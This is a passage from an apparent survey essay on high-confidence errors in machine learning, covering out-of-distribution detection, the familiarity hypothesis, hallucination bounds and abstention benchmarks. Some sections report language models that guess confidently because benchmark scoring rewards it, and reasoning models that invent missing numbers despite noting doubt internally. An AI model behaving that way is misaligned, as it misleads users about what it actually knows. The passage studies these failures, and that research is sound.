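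Of the 136 descriptions with enough images to check, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for sets from Domino, 49% for sets from PlaneSpot and 35% for sets of random errors, and only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a set were no more likely to be correct than others. The three students who saw the same set all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets from the two tools. These results confirm the need for a fresh sample, because a group of images can look like a weakness without being one.

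A model that outputs its intermediate steps should make the explanation easier. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand and then choose a label based on those predictions. For the cat-and-dog program, "whiskers" and "white" might be two such concepts. The method relies on the principle that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions, but this seems to hold only if the list of concepts is complete enough. If no concept distinguishes two classes, the model can predict every concept correctly and still choose the wrong label.

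### Automated searches of language models

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) again used an oracle with a limited budget, but this time asked it whether an error belonged with the others. When they asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, it wrongly answered Montreal. The mistake might have been isolated, or the model might have been treating cold places as northern ones. When they asked which way someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go, it wrongly answered south, which fits the second explanation.

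The experiments used online comments and internal data from Llama 3.1, with groups that people had already defined. A small classifier learned to recognize comments in a group called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy, using the oracle's answers on only 250 of about 12,500 examples. The best strategy was to ask about the examples on which the classifier was least certain. This uncertainty belonged to the classifier that was learning the pattern, so the result does not support looking for a model's confident errors among that model's uncertain predictions. The classifier needed a few hundred answers for groups with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, but improved little on some groups based on readers' reactions, even with nearly 1,000.

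Other programs write their own test questions. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) began with 40 Wikipedia paragraphs and had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each. In every later round, their program chose paragraphs similar to those the tested model had done badly on. On average, the eight tested models got 38% of the program's questions wrong, compared with 30% of the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier program.

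When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead, the cumulative error rate barely rose from round to round. This is good evidence that factual errors in these language models cluster without anyone planting the clusters. But a small model they trained to predict the failures was right less than 70% of the time, so much of the pattern remained hard to capture. The results also depend on the first 40 paragraphs, because the algorithm may never find a weakness that resembles none of the early failures.

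*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by dividing the budget between questions on new topics and variations on earlier questions. It uses a bandit-style rule, much like the one in the 2017 algorithm, to choose which to try next. The paper describes the goal with a score that counts at most m failures of any one kind. If m is 5, twenty failures of one kind score 5, while twenty split evenly among four kinds score 20. This score handles repeated finds more simply than Bansal and Weld's formula, but the program uses it only as a guide rather than maximizing it directly.

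When the program targeted Llama 3.1 8B, the model failed between 71% and 90% of its questions, depending on the subject, compared with 38% to 67% of the questions from an earlier program, AutoDetect. The questions were designed to be difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Some failures may also come from unanswerable questions, which a model will usually "fail". Human reviewers rated about 94% of the questions they checked as answerable.

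Huang and colleagues analysed the failures of five models in this way, and between 32% and 51% of each model's failures fitted into no cluster. Those failures might be isolated, or they might share a cause that the clustering program's features do not capture. In either case, a search that looks near earlier errors has no good way to find more like them.

Neither of these question-writing programs uses the tested model's confidence. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model was nearly certain or was choosing almost at random among the options. The programs therefore find many weaknesses but do not show how many are high-confidence errors. Counting those would require a reliable measure of a language model's confidence.

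## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployed system has to recognize an unfamiliar input without knowing its true label. The simplest signal is the model's own confidence, which Dietterich's group tried around 2011 on the classifier of stream insects. The classifier had to give every leaf and unlisted insect one of its 54 labels, but the group hoped that these aliens would fall near the borders between categories, where confidence is low, so they tried rejecting every image below a confidence threshold. At the threshold where the two kinds of error were equally common, the classifier rejected more than 20% of the insects from its known categories and accepted more than 20% of the aliens. Dietterich called this error rate unacceptably high.

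The group also trained a separate anomaly detector on examples of the letters A and B, then tested whether it could tell them from the letters C to Z. It did better than a rule based on confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters. Both results are now dated, but the reasons why confidence is a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs still apply.

### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

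"Uncertain is not unknown", as Boult and colleagues put it in *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, and unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Most classifiers compute a score for each category, called a *logit*, and turn the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

P(k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / [exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + …]

If the cat-and-dog program gives a photograph a logit of 10 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", its confidence in "cat" is 0.88. Logits of 3 and 1 also give 0.88, because softmax depends only on the gap between them, but these lower logits may mean that the photograph hardly resembles either animal. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out that softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". The same kind of normalization over known classes gave the COVID-19 patient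 a listed disease with confidence 0.96.

A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers were unsure about many ImageNet photographs that showed several kinds of object at once, but they were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet category, as they were about ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of nominal images (those from the training categories) also accepted more than 60% of alien images (those from other categories) on average.

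Confidence can even approach certainty as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common type of network. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The space of inputs then splits into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The proof multiplies an input x by a larger and larger number α:

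1. The regions are convex and there are finitely many of them, so αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
2. From then on, each logit follows a straight line as α grows. Unless the steepest two lines have the same slope, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps widening.
3. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so confidence approaches 1.

Suppose two logits are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. The first exceeds the second by 0.2α − 1, so confidence in the first category is 0.5 at α = 5, 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50. Dividing every logit by a constant, a standard way to improve calibration, only slows the rise.

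The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues found the effect in images too. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about it, then forced the pixel values back into the permitted range. For each of four networks, confidence stayed above 95% in at least 98.7% of cases.

On real photographs the problem is milder. One network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of those ten kinds and 0.80 on house numbers. That drop was too small to be much use, since a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Hein and colleagues then trained the network to be unsure about noise, and its average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on photographs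 from CIFAR-100, which has 100 other categories.

### Why a model of the data fails too

Unlike a classifier, which learns only what separates its categories, a *density model* learns how probable each possible image is, so it could be used to reject unfamiliar images by their low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and found that it gave higher densities to images of house numbers. It needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for house numbers. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which means that a typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

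Two other types of density model failed in the same way, and Glow also failed on other pairs of datasets, such as celebrity faces and house numbers. The failure did not occur in reverse, as a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap for a simplified version of Glow using the averages and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model. House numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they lie close to the centre of the distribution, where density is high.

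An input can have high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect it came from a different coin. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, doubt that this explains why models assign high density to images of house numbers. They attribute the result to models estimating the density badly.

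According to Li and colleagues, detection also depends on where the aliens are, so better estimates would not be enough. In their simplest example, nominal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and aliens follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 1.5 is 2.7 times as probable among aliens as among nominal data, while −1.5 is about 150 times less probable. Even a perfect model of the nominal data gives both values the same density, so no amount of nominal data can reveal this difference.

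Density works much better on features from a large pretrained network than on raw pixels. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen alien a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen nominal input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average of 0.975 over nine pairs of datasets for a simple score computed on features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained on a huge collection of images. The worst pair was CIFAR-10 against house numbers, at 0.83. An older density-based method scored 0.14 on that pair, much worse than guessing.

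### The familiarity hypothesis

One simple detector had long done better than these failures would suggest. It takes the largest logit itself, before softmax discards its size, and treats a small value as the sign of an alien. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, set out to explain why this works. Each logit is a weighted sum of the network's features:

ℓₖ = w₁ₖz₁ + w₂ₖz₂ + …

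Here zⱼ measures how strongly feature j, such as a patch of fur or a wheel, shows up in the image. Suppose a network that has never seen an elephant gets a photograph of one. Under this hypothesis, the largest logit is small because familiar features such as fur and wheels are missing, and the detector responds to that absence. New features such as the trunk and tusks have little effect on the logit.

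The most direct evidence comes from counting active features. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, images from those categories activated about ten features above a certain level, and images from the other four categories activated about six. Training had moved the six familiar categories outward into separate clusters, while most of the unfamiliar images stayed in the middle. This helps to explain why detectors that look for outliers did badly on such networks. In one experiment that Dietterich reports, two of these detectors scored 0.51 and 0.44, while the largest logit scored 0.72.

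Dietterich and Guyer also checked that the missing features belonged to the objects, not the background. They blurred the object in each nominal photograph and noted which features weakened. Across 857 photographs from new categories, the features that blurring weakens and that normally raise a category's logit accounted for virtually all the variation in the anomaly score. In the photograph with the highest anomaly score, these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and all the others together lowered it by 1.3.

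They then tested three predictions, with less decisive results. The first was that the largest logit would beat the *Mahalanobis* method, which measures how far an image's features are from the average of the nearest category. It did on all five datasets, scoring 0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The second was that hiding a familiar object would cause false alarms. Blurring the nominal objects did reduce the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, but most theories would predict this because a blurred image is unlike the training images. The third was that training on extra categories would help. Adding 80 raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89 on CIFAR-100, though almost anyone would expect that too.

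The first prediction has not held up on newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that takes its unfamiliar inputs from ImageNet's own validation set, found that Mahalanobis-type methods did best on six of eight networks, though only slightly. Distance seems to become useful once a network has features rich enough to represent the unfamiliar inputs. This does not refute the account of why the largest logit works, but it suggests that only particular detectors and networks rely on missing features, and that other methods can also work.

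Where the hypothesis holds, it predicts specific failures. A photograph of a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one should pass as familiar, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. To avoid this, Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. An adversary should be able to hide an unfamiliar object by adding anything that raises one logit. Dietterich's winged elephant should also pass as familiar. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), which builds on the hypothesis, likewise reports consistent misses when an image is anomalous because of a truly new feature.

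The white dog should also get past such a detector. The program associates a coat like this with cats, so the logit for "cat" is large. The detector misses this high-confidence error for the same reason it misses the unmodelled wings. It adds up familiar evidence and can't register that something doesn't fit.

Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to kittens that Blakemore and Cooper raised in 1970 among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens became virtually blind to lines in the other direction. When an experimenter shook a rod held upright, the kitten raised among vertical lines ran to play with it and the other ignored it. When the rod was horizontal, they did the reverse.

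### Near and far aliens in recent benchmarks

Researchers call aliens *near* if they resemble the nominal inputs and *far* if they don't. In the standard tests, which *DAVIS* (2026) follows, CIFAR-100 photographs are near aliens for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and house numbers and textures are far ones. The results below are from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). Its detector uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each image with the names of the nominal categories and with words for other things. The last column gives the share of aliens the detector mistakenly accepts when it accepts 95% of nominal images.

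| Nominal images | Aliens | AUROC | Aliens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.000 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.842 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.000 | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects outside its 1,000 categories (near) | 0.842 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 can still miss most aliens. If a stream classifier had a detector with the ImageNet figures for near aliens, and a net held 9,500 listed insects and 500 aliens, the detector would raise 475 false alarms and catch 195 aliens, and the classifier would give each of the other 305 the name of a listed insect.

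Detecting far aliens is nearly a solved problem for ordinary photographs. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.996 for a detector that uses a language model that also takes images, and the detector accepts 4.3% of far aliens. Near aliens are still hard to detect, even with very large models. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the best detector for ResNet50, an old and fairly small network, accepted 80.2% of the aliens. The best detector for DINOv3-7B, a far larger and newer network, still accepted 64.4%.

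*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the underlying problem the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier tends to confuse a new category with a very similar old one, with high confidence. An unlisted mayfly that is given a listed mayfly's name with 0.95 confidence is an unknown unknown in both senses. A current detector would probably keep leaves out of the stream counts but let in many unlisted mayflies.

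Results on everyday photographs also carry over poorly to specialized data. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on an almond classification task that its designers chose for its simplicity. The detectors generally did worse than specialized ones, and CLIP also classified the almonds poorly. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and even supervised ones averaged only about 0.54.

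### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring rule won't make a classifier's outputs reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because those outputs measure other things. The classifier's confidence reflects how uncertain it is about which of its known labels to assign, and its features reflect whether the input is unusual in the representation that particular model has learned. Neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.54 at detecting the dogs, barely above chance, because nothing in training had required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, a distinction people find easy.

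To measure how well the features could separate nominal images from aliens, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both. They treated the error of this "oracle" as irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might do better. On a difficult set of near aliens, the oracle's error exceeded 5% even with the largest DINOv2 network. Real detectors performed much worse than the oracle, largely because they lacked information about which features to use. Choosing the best features for a given set of aliens improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best choice for one set made detection of others worse.

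The usual remedies have the same weakness:

- *An extra category for "anything else".* A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognized bottles and cans as aliens but not hamsters and mice.
- *Disagreement among several networks, or other measures of uncertainty about a model's parameters.* This uncertainty shrinks as nominal data accumulate, although aliens become no less likely to turn up.
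- *Training the network to be unsure about sample aliens.* This improved detection in most tests, but it cost more than 10% in accuracy on distorted versions of nominal images, which a good classifier should simply handle.

Li and colleagues' argument proves less than their title suggests. A detector that doesn't measure whether an input is unfamiliar can still usually give the right answer, and the familiarity hypothesis explains how. An airplane lacks most of the features that a cat-and-dog classifier uses, so its logits will often be small even though the classifier has learned nothing about airplanes. Li and colleagues show that nothing in training ensures this, and that detection fails when an alien shares the features that matter. This fits benchmark results well, since detectors do well on far aliens and badly on near ones.

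*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) attributes some of the apparent failure to faulty tests, and presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. In one benchmark of near aliens, the "unknown" set included a category on which the model had been trained. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than chance, and rose to 0.911 when that category was removed. This kind of error is not evidence about the detector, and better test design can eliminate it.

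### Who picks the aliens

Tests can also overstate how well a detector works. Researchers often tune a detector on half of a set of unfamiliar images and test it on the other half. This shows that the detector has not memorized individual images, but it may still have learned to recognize that particular dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by withholding the whole dataset during fitting. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector fitted in the usual way had an AUROC of 0.945. Fitting it on other sets of unfamiliar images lowered this to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no fitting. On ImageNet, the AUROC dropped from 0.989 to 0.917. Tuning a single number on a separate validation set did not inflate the results in this way, so the more modest results in this field are more believable.

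A withheld dataset still consists of things that somebody knew about, collected and labelled. In terms of Dietterich's nested regions, every alien in a benchmark lies inside the designers' known universe. A benchmark score carries over to real surprises only as far as they resemble the chosen aliens, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee to beat chance without some assumption about the aliens. Large pretrained models have probably seen house numbers, textures and most other things that a benchmark might use, so their features probably already represent these aliens, even though the aliens are outside the list of categories.

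Benchmarks also tend to test one kind of novelty at a time. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Dietterich supervised, notes that a vision system designed to spot new objects may fail when the lighting, the camera angle and the objects all change. The thesis proposes a benchmark of Serengeti wildlife photographs that mixes several kinds of novelty and requires a system to identify which kind it has encountered before responding.

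Another of Tematelewo's problems would not show up in any benchmark that scores each input separately. When dust blocks a rain gauge, the gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Existing methods catch the fault by comparing the gauge with its neighbours, but they struggle when a dust storm blocks a large cluster of gauges at once, because the neighbouring gauges also report zero.

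A fairer test would be to freeze a detector, deploy it, and have people label a random sample of the inputs that arrive afterwards, so that nobody chooses which aliens the detector is tested on. If aliens were rare, the sample would need to be large, and it would still contain only aliens that arrived before the test ended.

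## Language models and questions beyond their knowledge

A classifier of stream insects has to give even a leaf one of its 54 labels, whereas a language model can respond to almost any question and can say "I don't know". If it says so, or asks for a missing detail, the question is a known unknown. If it gives a fluent false answer with no hint of doubt, the result looks like a high-confidence error. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

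A language model's confidence is harder to measure. Lippmann and colleagues could use the usual definition, with a threshold of 0.65, because their models only chose among listed labels. For free text, researchers look at the probability the model gave to its words, ask it to state its confidence, or check whether it gives the same answer again. The tone of the answer may not match any of these measures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the Nature paper, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The changing dates suggest that the model had little confidence in any of them, though each answer was just a date, with no expression of doubt.

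### Whether anything is unmodelled for such a system

Language models commonly give every possible string of text a probability above zero, so in a narrow sense no text lies outside the model. But a model can give a sentence some probability without representing what would make it true. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". In both cases, a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the two openings are equally common, it gets at least half the endings wrong because it can't represent who the sentence is about.

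Current models can process far more text at once, which closes that gap, but they have others. They read text in chunks called tokens, so "DEEPSEEK" becomes D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. R1, a similar model from the same company that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

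A model may be able to represent even a disease that emerged after its training, once someone describes it in the prompt or the model finds it by searching. A model can also overlook something it can represent. Suppose someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The model has plenty of information about landlines, but its answer doesn't account for them. This resembles Oliver Hart's failure to think of the city's regulations.

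### Facts that appear once in training

Some false answers have a statistical cause that would remain even if the training text contained no errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day. Nobody can work out such a fact from other facts, as one can work out that 572 is less than 120,523. If each training document contains at most one such fact, then with probability at least 99%,

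false-statement rate ≥ m − c − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, c is the model's miscalibration, and F/H is the ratio of true facts of this kind to plausible false ones. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is m, the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document.

Suppose there are a million documents, half of them contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact. If miscalibration is 0.05, the bound is

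0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.44

so at least 44% of the model's statements about people's lunches will be false.

If the missing mass m is 0.5, about half of new documents would state a fact absent from the training data. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for each group of statements to which it gives the same probability, it produces them, in total, about as often as they occur in real text. A calibrated model must therefore put about half its probability on statements absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would state no falsehoods, but it would give zero probability to half of what people write. Its miscalibration would be about 0.5, which reduces the bound to zero.

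The theorem assumes that the documents are independent draws and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption fails if a person has the same lunch every day, and a model could learn that habit and make fewer mistakes.

A later version of the theorem covers questions, and allows the training data to include "I don't know" as a valid answer. Its proof turns the language model into a judge of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's own error rate is at least about twice the judge's, so a judge that misclassifies 10% of statements implies a model that gets about 20% of its answers wrong. Spelling is easy to judge, which is why these models rarely misspell words. A birthday absent from the training data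 is impossible to judge. For birthdays, the resulting bound is

false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose question appears with an answer only once, and δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is 18% minus δ. With only a million examples it falls to about 8% minus δ, although the true rate may be no lower.

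Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. They also deliberately made a model miscalibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the false statements, which the lower bound on false statements allows because it subtracts miscalibration.

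The first paper's title overstates its theorem. A program that looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" to every other question never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. The theorem also fails to explain some well-known mistakes. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, so few should appear only once, yet models have invented many fake titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may have too little capacity to store all the real ones.

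The false answers in the theorem can be low-confidence errors. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so its confidence in whatever date it produces is about 0.3%, far below any threshold that researchers use. The bound explains why a model produces statements it has no grounds for. These statements omit the uncertainty that is present in the model's probabilities.

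### Why models learn to guess

Developers train models further to make them useful and truthful, but they judge the results largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is p − L(1 − p), so answering pays only when

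p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise this threshold to 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

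Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show that the scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2% of the questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses one point, it scores −56 per hundred questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions said that only correct answers would receive credit, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of questions and scored slightly higher than o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, because it guessed correctly on some questions it had previously declined.

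In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
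|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. It also helps separate two kinds of wrong answer. For the first three models, about two thirds of the errors disappeared, mostly because the model contradicted itself when asked again. Those errors were known unknowns that a single answer didn't reveal. The remaining errors are closer to real high-confidence errors, since the model usually gave matching wrong answers. Only a third of Claude's errors disappeared, perhaps because it had already declined about a third of the questions, leaving fewer doubtful answers to catch. Two answers are a small sample, though, and the model judging their agreement can make mistakes.

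The models abstained more as the penalty stated in the question rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 and no consistency check, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by refusing to answer anything. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of a model's attempted answers were right.

The incentive argument is convincing but limited. The experiment shows that different scoring would make a remedy look better, but not that developers would then adopt it. GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate also shows that a developer can accept a lower accuracy score under the present tests. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so a model also has to judge the stakes itself. Access to web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when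 the search finds nothing.

GPT-5.5, released that April, still guessed often. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, it got 57% of questions right, the highest score until then, according to the website Live in the Future. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate covers only the 43% of questions it failed to get right, it answered somewhat more than a third of all questions incorrectly.

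### Tests with unanswerable questions

The first tests of how well language models can judge their own knowledge were somewhat encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the right prompt, a model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that larger models gave better-calibrated estimates. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Around the same time, other researchers began collecting questions that nobody can answer.

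In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 such collections, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some contained a false premise, and others left out a necessary detail or depended on personal opinion. To make some of the mathematics questions, they took an ordinary problem and deleted everything before the final sentence, leaving a question such as "How many eggs does she sell?" without the information needed to answer it. They tested 20 models and used a smaller language model to judge whether each reply abstained. Its verdicts matched people's on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

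Results varied widely with the type of question. Models did almost perfectly on one collection of questions with no known answer but caught almost none of the unanswerable cases in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered; Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion. On questions whose answers had changed since training ended, the more accurate models tended to abstain less, seemingly because they knew more of the old facts. These questions come closest to unmodelled situations, because the training data did not include the changes.

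Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics, where they had become more accurate on answerable problems. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens further improved its accuracy but not its abstention. When a problem left out necessary numbers, the models often made them up and solved the resulting problem.

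They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave final answers that did not reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain. The probable cause is training that rewards correct final answers on solvable problems and so never rewards a model for abstaining. If so, changing the reward could avoid the damage. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) names one possible remedy in its title. The AbstentionBench models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that GPT-5 makes significantly fewer false statements, especially when it reasons. Although reasoning can help a model find a true answer where one exists, it can still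 lead the model astray on questions that have none.

Abstention scores can be hard to interpret because a question may be unanswerable for everyone or only for one model. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this distinction and observes that earlier tests give each question the same category for every model. The distinction also matters for training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained with a stated reward for abstaining, between 0.2 and 0.8 of the reward for a right answer. At 0.8, the model should decline any question on which it has less than an 80% chance of being right. AbstentionBench labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so it would count some of those sensible refusals as mistakes.

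Another problem with invented questions is that a model may recognize their style. *Know2Guess* (2026) includes 240 synthetic questions with no supported answer in a test of 1,200, and treats a high abstention rate on them as behaviour under one particular design, not as proof of self-knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026), however, presents evidence that a model's behaviour on concepts that do not exist is a reliable guide to its behaviour on real but rare ones. That would make invented concepts useful for studying one-off facts, though even rare concepts are ones that somebody has written about.

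### Certificates of ignorance

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, tried to detect unknown unknowns directly. He had a language model, Qwen3-14B, combine pairs of questions from seven fields, such as biology and economics, into 7,347 new questions that no specialist in one field could answer. He called these questions unknown unknowns. He then trained the same model to respond with a "certificate" that names the gap between the fields, lists the concepts needed, suggests a search query and states how confident it is of its ignorance.

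Sahoo used a probe based on paraphrases to detect such questions. The model answers a question in its original wording and in four others, and software measures how much the five answers differ. A simple classifier then uses four summaries of those differences to sort the question into one of three kinds. Sahoo used 300 questions of each kind: ordinary exam questions as "known knowns", harder versions made with templates as "known unknowns", and the combined questions as "unknown unknowns". The probe classified 44.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

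With 900 questions, a gap of that size is very unlikely to be luck, but the labels depend only on where each question came from. Exam questions count as known and combined questions as unknown unknowns, regardless of how well the model answers them. The probe recognized 63% of the combined questions and only 19% of the ordinary ones. A likely explanation is that broad questions spanning two fields tend to get long answers, which vary more from one wording to the next. The score may also be somewhat inflated, because the paper's main text mentions no separate set of questions for testing the probe.

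The measures of the certificates have similar weaknesses. The certificates' average specificity was 0.967, but this score is just the number of concepts listed divided by four, capped at 1, so any four concepts score 1, even irrelevant ones. On 100 questions, training raised the overlap between the model's text and a reference list of concepts from 0.0421 to 0.0436, and the overlap increased on only 27 of them. All 735 questions in the main evaluation came from the "unknown unknown" set, so a model that issued a certificate for every question, including "What is 2 + 2?", would do just as well.

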